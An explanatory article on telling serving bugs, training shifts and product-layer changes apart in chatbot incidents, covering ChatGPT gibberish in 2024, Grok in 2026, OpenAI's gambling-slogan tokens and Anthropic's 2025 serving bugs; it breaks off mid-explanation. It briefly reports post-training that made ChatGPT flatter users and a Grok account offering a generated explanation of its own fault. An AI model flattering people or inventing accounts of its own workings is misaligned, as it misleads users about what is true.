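# Serving bugs and training changes in chatbot incidents, and how investigators told them apart

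## How a chatbot produces a reply and where faults can enter

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a large language model, a program that continues text. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers it uses to calculate which continuations of a text are likely. The weights stay fixed until the developer trains a new version. The serving stack, the hardware and software that run the trained model, uses the weights to produce replies. Users reach the model through a product, an app or a website, which has its own instructions to the model, default settings and stored conversations. Developers revise the weights, the serving stack and the product, and a mistake in any of them can make the replies worse.

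Users see only the text, so the complaint that a chatbot "got worse" could describe problems with different causes. OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) attributed a day of gibberish to faulty arithmetic on some of ChatGPT's processors. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) discussed new training that made ChatGPT flatter people in April 2025. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) described altered settings and instructions in the programming assistant Claude Code.

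Investigators often can't tell the cause of a fault from its symptoms, even when the symptoms are as different as gibberish and flattery. *Ekka* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a word problem about a sandwich order that Google's Gemma 3 model answered through two programs. The model got the right total, $29, through a trusted reference program, but got $100 through vLLM, a popular serving program that had a bug at the time. The wrong answer had the same neat line-by-line layout and came with no error message, so anyone who saw only that answer could reasonably have concluded that the model was bad at arithmetic. The bug cut the model's accuracy on one standard test by nearly 30%, and developers spent months on wrong diagnoses.

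### From request to reply

The user's message is only part of what the model receives. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how software assembles the full prompt for OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The prompt is a list of items that includes descriptions of the tools the model may use, and the operator's instructions in it carry more weight than the user's. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that the operator places before the conversation. The software resends the earlier conversation with every new message. If it loses part of that history, the model continues a different text, and the reply changes even though the model is the same. After assembling the prompt, the software splits it into tokens, the words or parts of words that a model takes in and puts out, each with its own number.

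Next the request goes to a server. Large services run many copies of a model, and *A Survey of LLM Inference Systems* (Pan and Li, 2025) describes load balancers that send each new request to the copy with the least work. These copies can run on different hardware. Claude, for example, runs on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). Claude's routing is also "sticky", which means follow-up messages tend to go back to the server that took the first one. One person can therefore have a whole conversation on a faulty server while a colleague with the same subscription notices nothing.

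The server turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a long series of layers, which mostly multiply them by the model's weights. The result is a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The server picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, so a reply of 300 tokens takes 300 rounds. A badly chosen token becomes part of the text the model continues from, but it doesn't necessarily ruin the rest of the reply. Anthropic says its tests missed real faults partly because Claude can recover from isolated mistakes.

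Kernels, the low-level programs that do the arithmetic on the chip, carry out these multiplications. Because the chips work most efficiently on large blocks of numbers, servers also use batching, which means processing several users' requests in one calculation. Both affect the result slightly even when nothing is broken, because computers round numbers and so the order of addition matters. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that the size of the batch can change this order. The probabilities computed for one user's request can therefore shift slightly depending on how busy the server is with other people's requests.

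Then comes sampling, the random choice of the next token according to the computed probabilities. Three settings shape it:

- Temperature divides the model's raw scores before the server converts them into probabilities. With raw score u for a token and temperature t, the token's probability is proportional to exp(u/t). Low temperatures favour the leading tokens, and at zero the server always takes the top one.
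- Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens.
- Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. For Claude, Anthropic typically sets p at 0.99 or 0.999.

After either kind of cut, the server divides each surviving probability by the survivors' total, so that they again add up to one.

The same weights can produce repetition, nonsense or readable prose depending on these settings. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) showed this in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, which introduced top-p sampling. They used OpenAI's GPT-2 and changed only the method of choosing tokens. Searching for the most probable overall text produced loops, in one case repeating the name of a Mexican university. Sampling from the full distribution produced incoherent text, because tens of thousands of individually unlikely tokens together have enough probability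 to be chosen regularly. Top-p sampling largely avoided both problems.

Finally, software converts the tokens back into text and displays it, usually piece by piece. This step can fail too. In *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) mention a program that showed certain characters correctly on the command line but wrongly when it ran as a server. They classified 929 bugs in five widely used programs for running models. Most caused crashes, which are easy to notice. Another 102 made the programs put out unexpected tokens. Of these, 37 produced garbled characters, 20 meaningless text, 13 repetition and 15 replies of abnormal length. The other 17 made outputs differ between set-ups even with all randomness switched off.

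### How training sets the probabilities

Training, rather than any of these steps, makes a polite, direct answer likely. The first and longest stage, on large amounts of text, produces a base model, which continues an instruction as it would any other text. Post-training, which uses examples and rewards, then turns the base model into an assistant with a characteristic manner.

OpenAI says it first trains the base model on good responses, some written by people and some by other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to prompts, the training system rates them, and an update to the weights makes high-rated kinds of response more likely and low-rated kinds less likely. The ratings come from reward signals, which are scores for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. One common source of these signals is a reward model,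 which *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes as a separate network that learns from people's rankings of alternative answers to predict which they will prefer.

Several signals usually act at once, and their relative weights shape the behaviour. A developer can therefore create a bad habit unintentionally, by adding a signal that happens to favour it or by weakening one that held it back. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports simplified experiments that vary the base model, the prompts and the reward separately, and finds that the base model's initial probabilities also strongly affect the outcome. If that carries over to full-scale systems, developers can't predict the habit from the reward alone.

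A prompt can also change how a model responds, sometimes drastically, but only while the prompt is present. *Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes training on instructions, which changes the model's weights, from placing examples in a prompt, which does not.

### Serving faults, training shifts and product-layer changes

A serving fault is an error in the serving stack that makes outputs differ from what the weights would produce if run correctly. It should appear on particular chips, server groups or software versions, while the same weights behave normally elsewhere. It may affect several models that share the defective code. It should begin when engineers deploy new code or configuration, and end when they fix that change or roll it back (restore the earlier version), without any retraining.

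A training shift changes behaviour through new weights, so the change appears wherever those weights are run correctly. Switching servers or cloud providers does not fix it, and neither does removing the system prompt. The previous version of the model should not have the problem on the same machines. To fix the problem at its source, the developer has to restore the old weights or train new ones.

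A product-layer change alters the prompts, default settings or stored conversation history around a model but leaves its weights and serving stack unchanged. Its effects should appear in one product and not in others that use the same model. The usual comparison is with the API, which lets outside programmers send requests without using the company's app. Anthropic's *System prompts* states, for example, that updates to the system prompt in the Claude apps do not apply to the API. If a new instruction in the app makes replies curt, a programmer who sends the same question through the API should see no difference, and removing the instruction should fix the app.

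Serving faults and training changes can produce the same symptoms. If every server runs the same defective kernel, the fault appears everywhere, just as a training change would, and only running the weights on independent software can tell the two apart. An improvement after a prompt change does not show that the prompt was at fault. In April 2025, OpenAI reduced its newly trained model's flattery by revising the system prompt, then restored the old model. Rolling back an entire release does not identify the cause either if the release included new weights, code and instructions.

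Knowing whether a model's weights have changed would help investigators tell a serving bug from a training change, but the model's name doesn't always show this. By May 2025, OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within a year, each with new post-training, without changing the name. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic promises programmers who use Claude that the weights behind a given model identifier never change, although the request router, safety filters and sampling code may. It also tells them that an infrastructure update is the most likely cause of unexpected changes in a previously stable model. That follows if the weights do stay fixed, but customers have to trust Anthropic on this.

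The phrase "correctly run" hides a further difficulty, since rounding makes some variation normal. Gu and colleagues propose a way to measure how much is too much. They run the model on trusted software twice, at the usual low precision (L) and at full precision (F), and once on the suspect software at low precision (S). For each component of the model they then compute

R = ‖S − F‖ / (‖L − F‖ + ε),

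where the bars denote the distance between two sets of outputs and ε guards against division by zero. When R is near 1, the suspect software strays from the full-precision result about as far as ordinary rounding would take it. The search is for the earliest component at which R rises and stays high. The method needs the weights, the code and a reference program that is itself correct, so it serves developers and users of open models far better than it serves a ChatGPT subscriber. Nor is the border perfectly sharp. About a fifth of the errors in the study's sample came from rounding alone, with no mistake in the program's logic, and people had still noticed the damage and reported it.

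### An example with numbers

Suppose someone asks for the capital of France, and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.92, "Lyon" 0.03 and all other tokens together 0.05. (The figures are invented.) On a healthy server that samples from the full distribution, about 30 answers in 1,000 begin with "Lyon". If a fault in the sampling code drops the most probable token, the remaining probabilities add up to 0.08, and rescaling raises "Lyon" to 0.03 / 0.08 = 0.375. That wrong answer is now more than twelve times as likely, and the right one cannot appear, although the model's weights have not changed. At temperature zero, a server that always answered "Paris" now always answers "Lyon", provided "Lyon" is the second most probable token. One of the bugs that Anthropic found in 2025 could remove the top token in this way.

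Such a fault would be obvious on a server where it affected every request. It is harder to detect if it affects only 1% of requests, spread across the whole service. Of 1,000 requests, the 990 unaffected ones would produce about 29.7 answers of "Lyon" and the 10 affected ones about 3.8. The total would rise from 30 to between 33 and 34, well within chance variation, and only about one "Lyon" in nine would come from the fault. A test that averages over all servers will probably miss it, and a user who complains about "Lyon" has most likely seen one of the model's ordinary errors.

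A training change leaves a different pattern. Suppose a user describes a bad business plan, and the old model responds with frank criticism with probability 0.7. That figure is the combined probability of all the replies that would count as frank, and each reply's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. New post-training then rewards agreeable answers, and the figure falls to 0.3. An engineer who draws 100 replies from each of several correctly working servers will count about 30 frank ones on every server, give or take about five, whichever chips the servers use. Loading the old weights on the same servers brings the count back to about 70. A single flattering reply would have been weak evidence of a change, because the old model already withheld frank criticism three times in ten.

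## Three incidents of garbled text

Garbled text from a chatbot can come from a bug in the code that serves it, but it may also originate in the developer's data. In February 2024 ChatGPT produced strings of unrelated words for several hours, which OpenAI attributed to faulty serving code. In August 2026 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, did much the same, and the cause remains unpublished. For much of 2026 OpenAI's models also inserted Chinese gambling slogans into program code and conversation titles. The best explanation so far begins with spam websites that got into OpenAI's data before the models existed.

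### ChatGPT, February 2024

On the afternoon of 20 February 2024, California time, ChatGPT users began posting screenshots of nonsensical answers. OpenAI said at 23:40 UTC that it was investigating, announced seven minutes later that it had identified the problem, and declared the service normal at 07:14 UTC the next day. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Went Berserk, Giving Nonsensical Responses All Night* put the repair at 11:14 a.m. Eastern, nine hours later. Gizmodo probably misread the time zone, since 07:14 UTC is 11:14 p.m. in California.

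404 Media reproduced one answer that contained the words "any medical today to the field of data". In another, quoted in PopSci's *ChatGPT has been generating bizarre nonsense (more than usual)* (2024), ChatGPT offered to "grasp-turn-tooth over a mind-ocean jello type". When asked what a computer is, it answered "a mouse of science, an easy draw of a sad few", according to *ChatGPT having a stroke?* (2024) on the linguistics blog Language Log. Some replies switched between Spanish and English, and others repeated one phrase until it filled the screen. A user on the ChatGPT subreddit, quoted by Gizmodo, noted that replies began normally and then became incoherent. Because the grammar was mostly intact, one Language Log reader compared the text to Wernicke's aphasia, a disorder in which people speak fluently but with little meaning.

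Users most often guessed that OpenAI had set the temperature too high. Bathgate explained in *ChatGPT has gone haywire, and nobody knows why* that programmers who use OpenAI's API can set the temperature anywhere from 0 to 2, while the ChatGPT website hides the setting. One user said that output above 1.5 was almost completely unstable. The guess was sensible because high temperatures make unlikely tokens more likely to be chosen, and the result looks a lot like what people were seeing. It fits the endless repetition less well, because loops are more typical of a program that sticks too closely to the most probable text.

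OpenAI published a different explanation about a day after the first notice. It said that an "optimization to the user experience" had introduced a bug, and that "inference kernels produced incorrect results when used in certain GPU configurations". GPUs are the chips that do most of the arithmetic for language models, and inference means running a finished model. By this account, the model's weights were fine, but the programs that multiplied by them produced wrong results on some machines.

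The rest of the write-up is harder to interpret. OpenAI wrote that a model's language consists of numbers that map to tokens, and that the bug was in the step where the model chooses these numbers. Literally, this means that the model picked the wrong entries from its numbered list of tokens. But neighbouring entries can be unrelated words, so consistently picking a neighbouring entry should have produced nonsense from the first word and broken the grammar. The replies began readably and kept their grammar, which fits better with errors in calculating the probabilities. Gizmodo also understood the statement this way.

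#### How a kernel can fail on some chips only

A large model often doesn't fit on one GPU, so the serving software splits each multiplication among several GPUs and combines their partial results. The code for this relies on assumptions about how many GPUs there are and how large a block of numbers each one handles. If engineers deploy it on machines where an assumption is false, the code may leave out part of a sum or count a part twice. The program doesn't crash, because the output is still a list of numbers of the right length.

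One commenter on Language Log passed on a theory that the code divided the raw scores by the wrong number, and that nobody noticed until the number of GPUs changed. OpenAI has never confirmed this. If a kernel divides every raw score u by a number twice as large as it should be, a token's probability becomes proportional to exp(u/(2t)) instead of exp(u/t), which has the same effect as doubling the temperature t. An engineer who had only the garbled replies could not tell whether someone had changed the temperature setting or a kernel had miscalculated.

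The capital of France example shows how small an error can produce stray tokens. On a healthy server, "Paris" had a probability of 92% and "Lyon" 3%, which left 5% for everything else. Suppose that 5% is spread evenly over 50,000 other tokens. (The real spread would be uneven, which makes the effect milder.) If the kernel divides the scores by 1.1, the chance of "Paris" falls to 81% and the combined chance of the other tokens rises to 15%. If it divides them by 2, "Paris" falls below 2% and nearly every answer begins with a stray token, because there are so many of them, even though each is still very unlikely.

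Errors also build up over a reply. If a fault makes one token in a hundred a wild choice, the first ten tokens have a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) of containing no wild choices, but a 300-token reply has only a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰). That would explain why the replies opened normally. A healthy system usually recovers from a single bad token, but a faulty server may produce another before the model recovers. The model may soon be continuing a passage of nonsense, which makes more nonsense fairly likely. The text can stay grammatical after it stops making sense, because far more words are grammatical at a given point in a sentence than make sense there.

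#### What OpenAI did not publish

The write-up runs to about 110 words. OpenAI did not name the operation that failed, the chips or configurations involved, or the optimization that introduced the bug. It also did not say what share of users or requests was affected, or which models were involved. Bathgate reported that the trouble seemed confined to GPT-4, and Gizmodo cited an X user who said the business version had it too. OpenAI also did not explain why its tests had missed the problem, how its engineers found the cause, or whether the fix was a corrected kernel or a rollback. When PopSci asked about the cause, the company pointed to its status page.

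Only seven minutes passed between "investigating" and "identified". Engineers may have started work before the public notice, or "identified" may have meant only that they knew which recent release had caused the problem. Either explanation is consistent with a serving fault. So is the quick repair, although restoring an older set of weights can also be quick. The case for a serving fault depends on OpenAI's own account, which fits the symptoms. OpenAI was in a position to know the cause, but nobody outside the company could have checked it.

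### Grok, August 2026

The complaints about Grok began on Wednesday 19 August 2026 and concerned Grok Lite, a version of the chatbot on the Grok website. The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026) describes a user who asked for a PDF and received several paragraphs of disconnected words, including "two for planets can practical and often cheese". Someone who typed only "balls" got a reply that began "app scale designs with that and to your horse choose batch". TechCrunch, the technology news site that broke the story, could not reproduce the problem. Gizmodo's *Grok Is Having a Hard Time* reports that TechCrunch also heard from a user whose source links led to websites about reinforcement learning research.

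The only explanation came in a post on X, which attributed the "pure word salad" to a "rare temporary generation glitch". The American Bazaar presented this as a statement from the company. Gizmodo reported more carefully that the official Grok account had posted it in reply to one user's complaint. That account posts text generated by the chatbot, and a language model normally has no information about the servers that run it. If asked why it is malfunctioning, it will produce a plausible explanation, much as it would for any other question. The phrase "generation glitch" also carries little information, since it only restates that the generated text was wrong.

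According to the same post, xAI's status page showed every Grok service running with no incidents. That is compatible with garbled output, because status pages mostly track whether a service responds, and a server that promptly returns nonsense counts as available. OpenAI's status page was unusual in listing "unexpected responses" in 2024. A status page with no incidents is therefore weak evidence that nothing had broken, and it isn't evidence about the kind of fault.

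The location of the problem is more informative. The American Bazaar found no similar reports from people who used Grok inside X, and TecnoAndroid's *Grok impazzisce sul web* reported that the mobile apps were unaffected. A fault limited to the website could come from its prompts or settings, or from a separate group of servers that handles its traffic. If Grok Lite had its own weights, perhaps those of a smaller and cheaper model, a bad update to them would have shown up in the same place. xAI had released a new foundation model in July, but that release is a poor explanation for a problem that began a month later, on a Wednesday in mid-August.

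Accounts of the symptoms differ. According to TecnoAndroid, replies started sensibly and then turned into nonsense, as ChatGPT's had in 2024. The samples in The American Bazaar were nonsense from the first words. If both accounts are accurate, the fault was more severe on some requests than on others, which would be consistent with a problem on only some servers, but nobody has published enough examples to establish this.

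The Grok account advised users to start a new chat or generate the reply again. TecnoAndroid reported that this worked for most people, but some told The American Bazaar that the gibberish continued after they refreshed the page. Even if the advice had always worked, that would not have identified the cause, because a new chat may go to a different server and also removes the garbled text that the model would otherwise continue. The reports had stopped by Friday. xAI gave no technical details then and has not published an explanation since, so a serving fault is only a reasonable guess.

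### Gambling slogans from OpenAI's models, 2026

In early 2026, programmers using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, began finding Chinese gambling slogans in its messages. Ryan_Rosztoczy1, in *Chinese gambling characters in Codex CLI message and code output?*, told OpenAI's developer forum that Codex had also written them into a file. Another user posted a log from 20 February in which Codex, running the model GPT-5.3-Codex, finished a message in Japanese by asking whether its test plan was acceptable. It then produced a run of plus and hash signs, the name of a tool, an Armenian word, a Chinese phrase about winning the lottery every day, and a correctly written command to print the date.

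The garbled output was apparently a failed tool call, a request for the surrounding software to run a program. Models mark such requests with special tokens so that the software can intercept them, but this one came out as ordinary text with stray text in the middle. The user who posted the log said that Chinese appeared only in long conversations, and that an earlier Codex model did the same task without it. The failed reply in the log had 37,759 tokens of input, about 15% of the model's limit, so the failure could occur well below that limit.

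The slogans soon appeared outside Codex. *Is ChatGPT hacked?* describes a GPT-5.2 model, used through the API, that produced a stream of lottery and betting names, with some Thai, where a tool call should have been. The system prompt contained no Chinese and web search was off, which ruled out the most obvious sources of the phrases. *5.4 API Chinese Characters shown in responses during tool calls* reports the same problem with GPT-5.4 at a business that had not changed its own software. The problem had begun the week before the report. *Codex Automations leak heartbeat metadata and generate unrelated Chinese text* describes scheduled Codex tasks that also ended with stray gambling words after otherwise normal reports.

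Forum users suggested covert advertising, a security breach, broken text encoding or a contaminated post-training dataset as the cause. OpenAI's support staff asked for the identifiers of affected requests. The Chinese technology site ifanr (爱范儿) later pieced together the history in *为什么ChatGPT总爱在标题里塞色情赌博小广告？* (2026) ("Why does ChatGPT keep putting pornography and gambling adverts in titles?"). It reports that by April the slogans were so familiar that when a programmer on a Chinese forum worried that hackers had broken into the service he used to access GPT, others congratulated him on getting the genuine model. On 25 July OpenAI's support staff wrote that the company knew of the problem and expected future model updates to solve it. In mid-August similar fragments began to appear at the end of ChatGPT's automatically generated conversation titles.

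#### How adverts became tokens

The most detailed evidence predates the incidents. *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines the vocabulary that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o and kept for GPT-5. A vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens that a model can read and write, and developers usually build it before they train the model. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts from single bytes. A program finds the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often in a large sample of text, merges the pair into a new unit, and repeats this until the list reaches the desired size. Common words end up as single tokens, and so does any phrase that thousands of web pages repeat letter for letter.

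Advertisers plant the names of gambling and pornography sites on other people's web pages so that search engines will index them, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. One such name appeared on a page of the US National Institutes of Health and in at least five of GPT-4o's Chinese tokens. Spam repeats long phrases word for word, which ordinary Chinese prose rarely does, so few other phrases were common enough to displace the adverts from the longer entries in the token list.

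Zhang and colleagues had six experts label every token of more than two Chinese characters in the GPT-4o vocabulary. The experts classed 773, or 46.6%, as polluted, including 459 for online gambling and 219 for adult content. GPT-4's older vocabulary had no polluted tokens. The researchers used a model trained on the experts' judgements to label DeepSeek's vocabulary, and it classed 17 tokens, or 0.17%, as polluted.

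They also tested whether OpenAI's models could handle these tokens. In one test, they asked each model to explain a phrase, and DeepSeek-V3 judged the explanation. In another, they asked the model to repeat the phrase exactly. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for ordinary and polluted Chinese tokens.

| Model | Explain, ordinary | Explain, polluted | Repeat, ordinary | Repeat, polluted |
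|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (older vocabulary) | 86.1 | 72.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-4o | 88.0 | 43.7 | 96.0 | 54.2 |
| GPT-4.5 preview | 81.8 | 47.9 | 97.1 | 60.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.2 | 46.2 | 96.7 | 51.7 |

GPT-4o fails to repeat the phrases nearly half the time, even though copying a phrase requires no knowledge of its meaning. It receives each phrase as a single token, whereas GPT-4 Turbo receives the same phrases as several shorter, familiar tokens and copies them perfectly. The two models differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tokens, but it strongly suggests that they cause the difficulty. This explanation also fits the API customer's observation in 2026 that ChatGPT could not translate the slogans an OpenAI model had produced, while Google's Gemini translated them easily.

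It is less clear why the models cope so badly. Zhang and colleagues suggest, as an assumption, that the phrases were common in the first stage of training and absent from later stages. They checked this briefly and found, in a public collection of web text, a news page with spam at its top and bottom, in which one gambling token appeared 67 times. Pages like that would teach a model that one advert tends to follow another without teaching it what any of them means. 爱范儿's article gives a different explanation, in which OpenAI built the vocabulary from dirty text but cleaned the data before training the model, so the model hardly ever saw these tokens.

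The difference matters for the incidents of 2026. Training normally lowers the score of a token that is never the right continuation, so a token that was rare in the training data should seldom appear in the output. But a token that often appeared there in runs of spam could also be output in runs, once something had triggered the first, and the API customer's log does contain one betting name after another. This favours the paper's version, though only OpenAI could confirm it from the training data.

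#### What set them off

Zhang and colleagues put polluted tokens into the models' prompts and studied the output, but in 2026 the slogans appeared in conversations that contained no such tokens. The paper explains why these tokens exist and why the models mishandle them. It has no results on why a model would produce one unprompted, and it doesn't discuss conversation titles.

The only detailed explanation proposed for the garbled titles is an inference by Peng Haixing, a journalist at 爱范儿. A 2023 record of ChatGPT's network traffic shows the website requesting the title separately. Peng suspects that a smaller model writes the titles, because they often arrive before the answer and can be garbled when the answer is clean. In one of Peng's own titles, the Chinese words were followed by English notes, including "Wait must Chinese 1-4 words", which look like a model's private reasoning about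 its instructions. Another ended in the same plus and hash signs as the Japanese user's log. Some of the stray words were related in meaning to the title. For instance, a title about filling in one's education ended with an Armenian word stem for "level".

Peng concludes that the title model often fails to stop when the title is complete. It then has to keep producing text, which may be a related foreign word, a fragment of its reasoning or an advert. This fits the examples well and would connect the titles with the tool calls, because in both cases the model had reached the end of a piece of text and should have produced a special token, either to stop or to hand over to the software. But the examples are few, the traffic record is three years old, and OpenAI has not described how it makes titles.

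Even if Peng is right, something must have caused the special token to go missing. The cause could be in the model's weights. The slogans appeared in several products and with several models, as a fault from training would, and OpenAI's promise of a fix in future models suggests that its engineers thought so too. Other reports point to the software around the model. The customer with the GPT-5.2 model had used two settings that restrict tool calls, one of which set the maximum number of calls to zero. After removing them, the customer could no longer reproduce the problem, but admitted that this might be a coincidence. A model that has tools in its instructions but may not call any might plausibly write the call out as text. The GPT-5.4 customers whose trouble began in a particular week, with no change on their side, may have been affected by a change in OpenAI's serving stack or a new version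 of the model.

爱范儿 reports that by September the slogans had nearly vanished from answers and become rarer in titles. New weights could have caused this, as could a filter that rejects titles with suspicious words, which Peng considers possible.

### What garbled text can show about its cause

Incoherent output is good evidence that something went wrong in choosing tokens, but the fault could be in the weights, the arithmetic, the sampling settings or the text so far. The particular kind of nonsense is also weak evidence of the cause. Gambling slogans were such a reliable sign of OpenAI's vocabulary that programmers took them as proof of a genuine GPT model, but the slogans didn't show why a reply had gone wrong. The stray Thai and Chinese characters in some of Claude's answers in 2025 looked similar and came from a serving bug.

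How widespread the nonsense is and how suddenly it starts are better clues. Developers test new weights before release, and they would probably notice if a model answered a large share of ordinary questions with nonsense. So when a chatbot that worked in the morning produces nonsense in the afternoon, a mistake in newly deployed code or settings is more likely than bad training. But a fault that appears only once in several thousand tool calls can easily go unnoticed in testing, whether it comes from the weights or the servers. Training faults that reach many users tend to produce fluent text. One example is the habit of mentioning goblins, which OpenAI later traced to a training reward. However, fluent errors don't always come from training. The bug that made Gemma misprice a sandwich order also produced fluent text.

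Outsiders could test the cause of the gambling slogans more directly. Zhang and colleagues note that gpt-oss, a family of models whose weights OpenAI has made public, uses the same vocabulary. Anyone can run those weights on independent software and set up long conversations with many tool calls. If slogans appeared, OpenAI's servers could not have caused those cases, and the explanation based on vocabulary and training would be much stronger. If none appeared, the result would be harder to interpret, since gpt-oss and the GPT-5 models have different weights.

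## The three serving bugs behind Claude's weak answers in 2025

In August and early September 2025, three separate bugs in Anthropic's serving stack made some of Claude's answers worse. A few replies contained stray Thai or Chinese characters, while others were readable but weaker than users expected. On 17 September Anthropic published a postmortem explaining what had failed and why. It is much more detailed than OpenAI's note on the gibberish of 2024, and it traces one bug to the rounding of individual numbers.

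Claude models come in three sizes, called Haiku, Sonnet and Opus from smallest to largest, and Anthropic runs several generations at once. Customers reach the models through Anthropic's apps and API or two cloud services, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI. The bugs overlapped in time but affected different models and services.

| Bug | Dates in 2025 | Models | Services |
|---|---|---|---|
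| Routing: short requests went to servers set up for very long ones | 5 August to 4 September, when the fix began to go out | Sonnet 4 | Mostly Anthropic's own |
| Corruption: unlikely tokens received high probabilities | 25 August to 2 September | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Anthropic's own only |
| Top-k: the most probable token sometimes disappeared | 25 or 26 August to 12 September | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 | Anthropic's own only |

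### From complaints to an investigation

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first tell their reports from the usual variation in feedback. Complaints that a model has got worse often turn out to be unfounded, as the programmer Simon Willison noted in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*. By late August, users were complaining frequently and persistently enough for Anthropic to open an investigation.

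Anthropic's public notices show that its engineers found the faults one at a time. *Outage in Anthropic* (2025), a page from the status-monitoring service IsDown, preserves the notice of 29 August, in which Anthropic announced that Opus 4.1 had given worse answers to some requests from 17:30 UTC on 25 August to 02:00 UTC on 28 August. Anthropic said users might have seen "lower intelligence, malformed responses or issues with tool calling in Claude Code". It blamed a new release of its serving software, which it had already rolled back for Opus 4.1 and was still rolling back for Opus 4.

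The dates match the corruption bug's, so the notice almost certainly describes it. But Sonnet 4 had the same bug until 2 September, four days after the notice. Anthropic's engineers had apparently linked the problem to a particular release but not yet realised that it also affected Sonnet 4. They could stop the damage to Opus by rolling back the release, even if they didn't know which part of it was defective.

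Anthropic posted later notices in *Model output quality* (2025), an incident report on its status page. On 9 September the company described two further bugs, one in Sonnet 4 and another in Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4, and denied that it ever deliberately lowers quality. On 12 September it added Opus 3 to the list of affected models and said it had found the root causes.

### Short requests on the wrong servers

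A model's context window is the largest amount of text it can take in at once. In August 2025 Anthropic was preparing to offer Sonnet 4 with a window of a million tokens and had configured some servers for it. On 5 August Anthropic's routing software began sending some ordinary, much shorter requests to those servers, where they got worse answers.

At first the bug misrouted about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to the load-balancing software, which spreads requests among servers, unintentionally sent many more short requests to the long-context machines. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Misrouting was much rarer on the cloud services, where it peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI.

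Anthropic does not explain why the long-context servers answered short requests badly. Developers often extend a model's context window by rescaling the numbers that encode each token's position, which can reduce accuracy somewhat on short texts. Something like that may have happened here. It is also unclear whether those servers used the same weights as the others. If they used a version trained further on long texts, each server may have worked as designed, and the only mistake was sending it short requests. Even then, the fault was in the serving stack, because routing is part of it and Anthropic could fix the problem without training a model.

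About 30% of the Claude Code users active in this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. This figure is much larger than 0.8% or 16% because it is a share of users rather than messages, and one user may send hundreds of messages. It includes people who had a single poor reply and may not have noticed.

Claude's "sticky" routing, which tends to keep a conversation on the server where it started, made the harm very uneven. Suppose 1,000 people each send 50 messages in one conversation, and the router misdirects 0.8% of the traffic, or 400 messages. If the router chose a server separately for each message, about 330 people would get at least one bad reply, and most of them would get exactly one. If it chose once per conversation, eight people would get 50 bad replies each and the rest would get none. Those eight would be certain that Claude had deteriorated, and nearly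 everyone they asked would disagree. Claude's actual routing was between these two cases.

Anthropic began deploying a fix on 4 September, and the status notice of 9 September listed the issue as resolved. According to the postmortem, however, the rollout was completed only by 16 September on Anthropic's own service and Vertex AI, and by 18 September on Bedrock. A customer who still had trouble on 10 September could therefore still have been affected by the bug.

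### Unlikely tokens with high probabilities

On 25 August Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to the servers that ran Claude on TPUs, Google's machine learning chips. A performance optimisation occasionally gave a high probability to a token that should have been very rare in its context. Someone who asked a question in English might see a Thai greeting, "สวัสดี", in the middle of the answer. The same fault could also cause obvious syntax errors in code.

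Claude's stray characters resemble the Chinese gambling slogans that OpenAI's models produced for months in 2026, but Claude's appeared only on Anthropic's own service and stopped when the company undid a particular change. The gibberish ChatGPT produced in 2024 is a closer match, since OpenAI also blamed an optimisation that failed on certain hardware. Claude's fault probably affected a much smaller share of tokens, which would explain why the text around the stray word still made sense.

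Anthropic published less about this bug than about the others. It did not name the optimisation or the faulty setting, and it did not give the share of requests affected, saying only that the bug affected "a small subset of users". The dates also conflict slightly. According to the postmortem, the bug stopped affecting Opus 4 on 28 August, but the notice of 29 August described the rollback for that model as still under way.

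Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process. The test should catch Thai in an English answer, but not a misplaced bracket or an ordinary English word in the wrong place, which the same fault could presumably also produce.

### How the most probable token disappeared

The top-k bug, which arose in the sampling code, took the longest to explain because an older problem and its fix had hidden it.

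Claude's servers use top-p sampling, which keeps only the most probable tokens, so they need to sort tokens by probability. Claude's models are too large for one chip, so each is split across tens of chips or more, and so are the probabilities. Sorting them requires moving data between chips for every token of every reply, so engineers look for shortcuts.

#### The workaround of December 2024

In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers discovered that Claude's TPU code occasionally dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero. The server should always choose that token at zero temperature, so the error is relatively easy to notice. They added a workaround for the symptom and found the cause only later.

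The cause was a mismatch in numerical precision. Claude's models calculate the probabilities in bf16, a 16-bit number format with only two or three significant decimal digits. The part of the TPU that handles such lists of numbers works natively in fp32, a 32-bit format with about seven digits. XLA, the compiler that translates the engineers' code into instructions for the chip, may therefore run some operations in fp32 to make them faster. The setting `xla_allow_excess_precision`, which is on by default, permits this.

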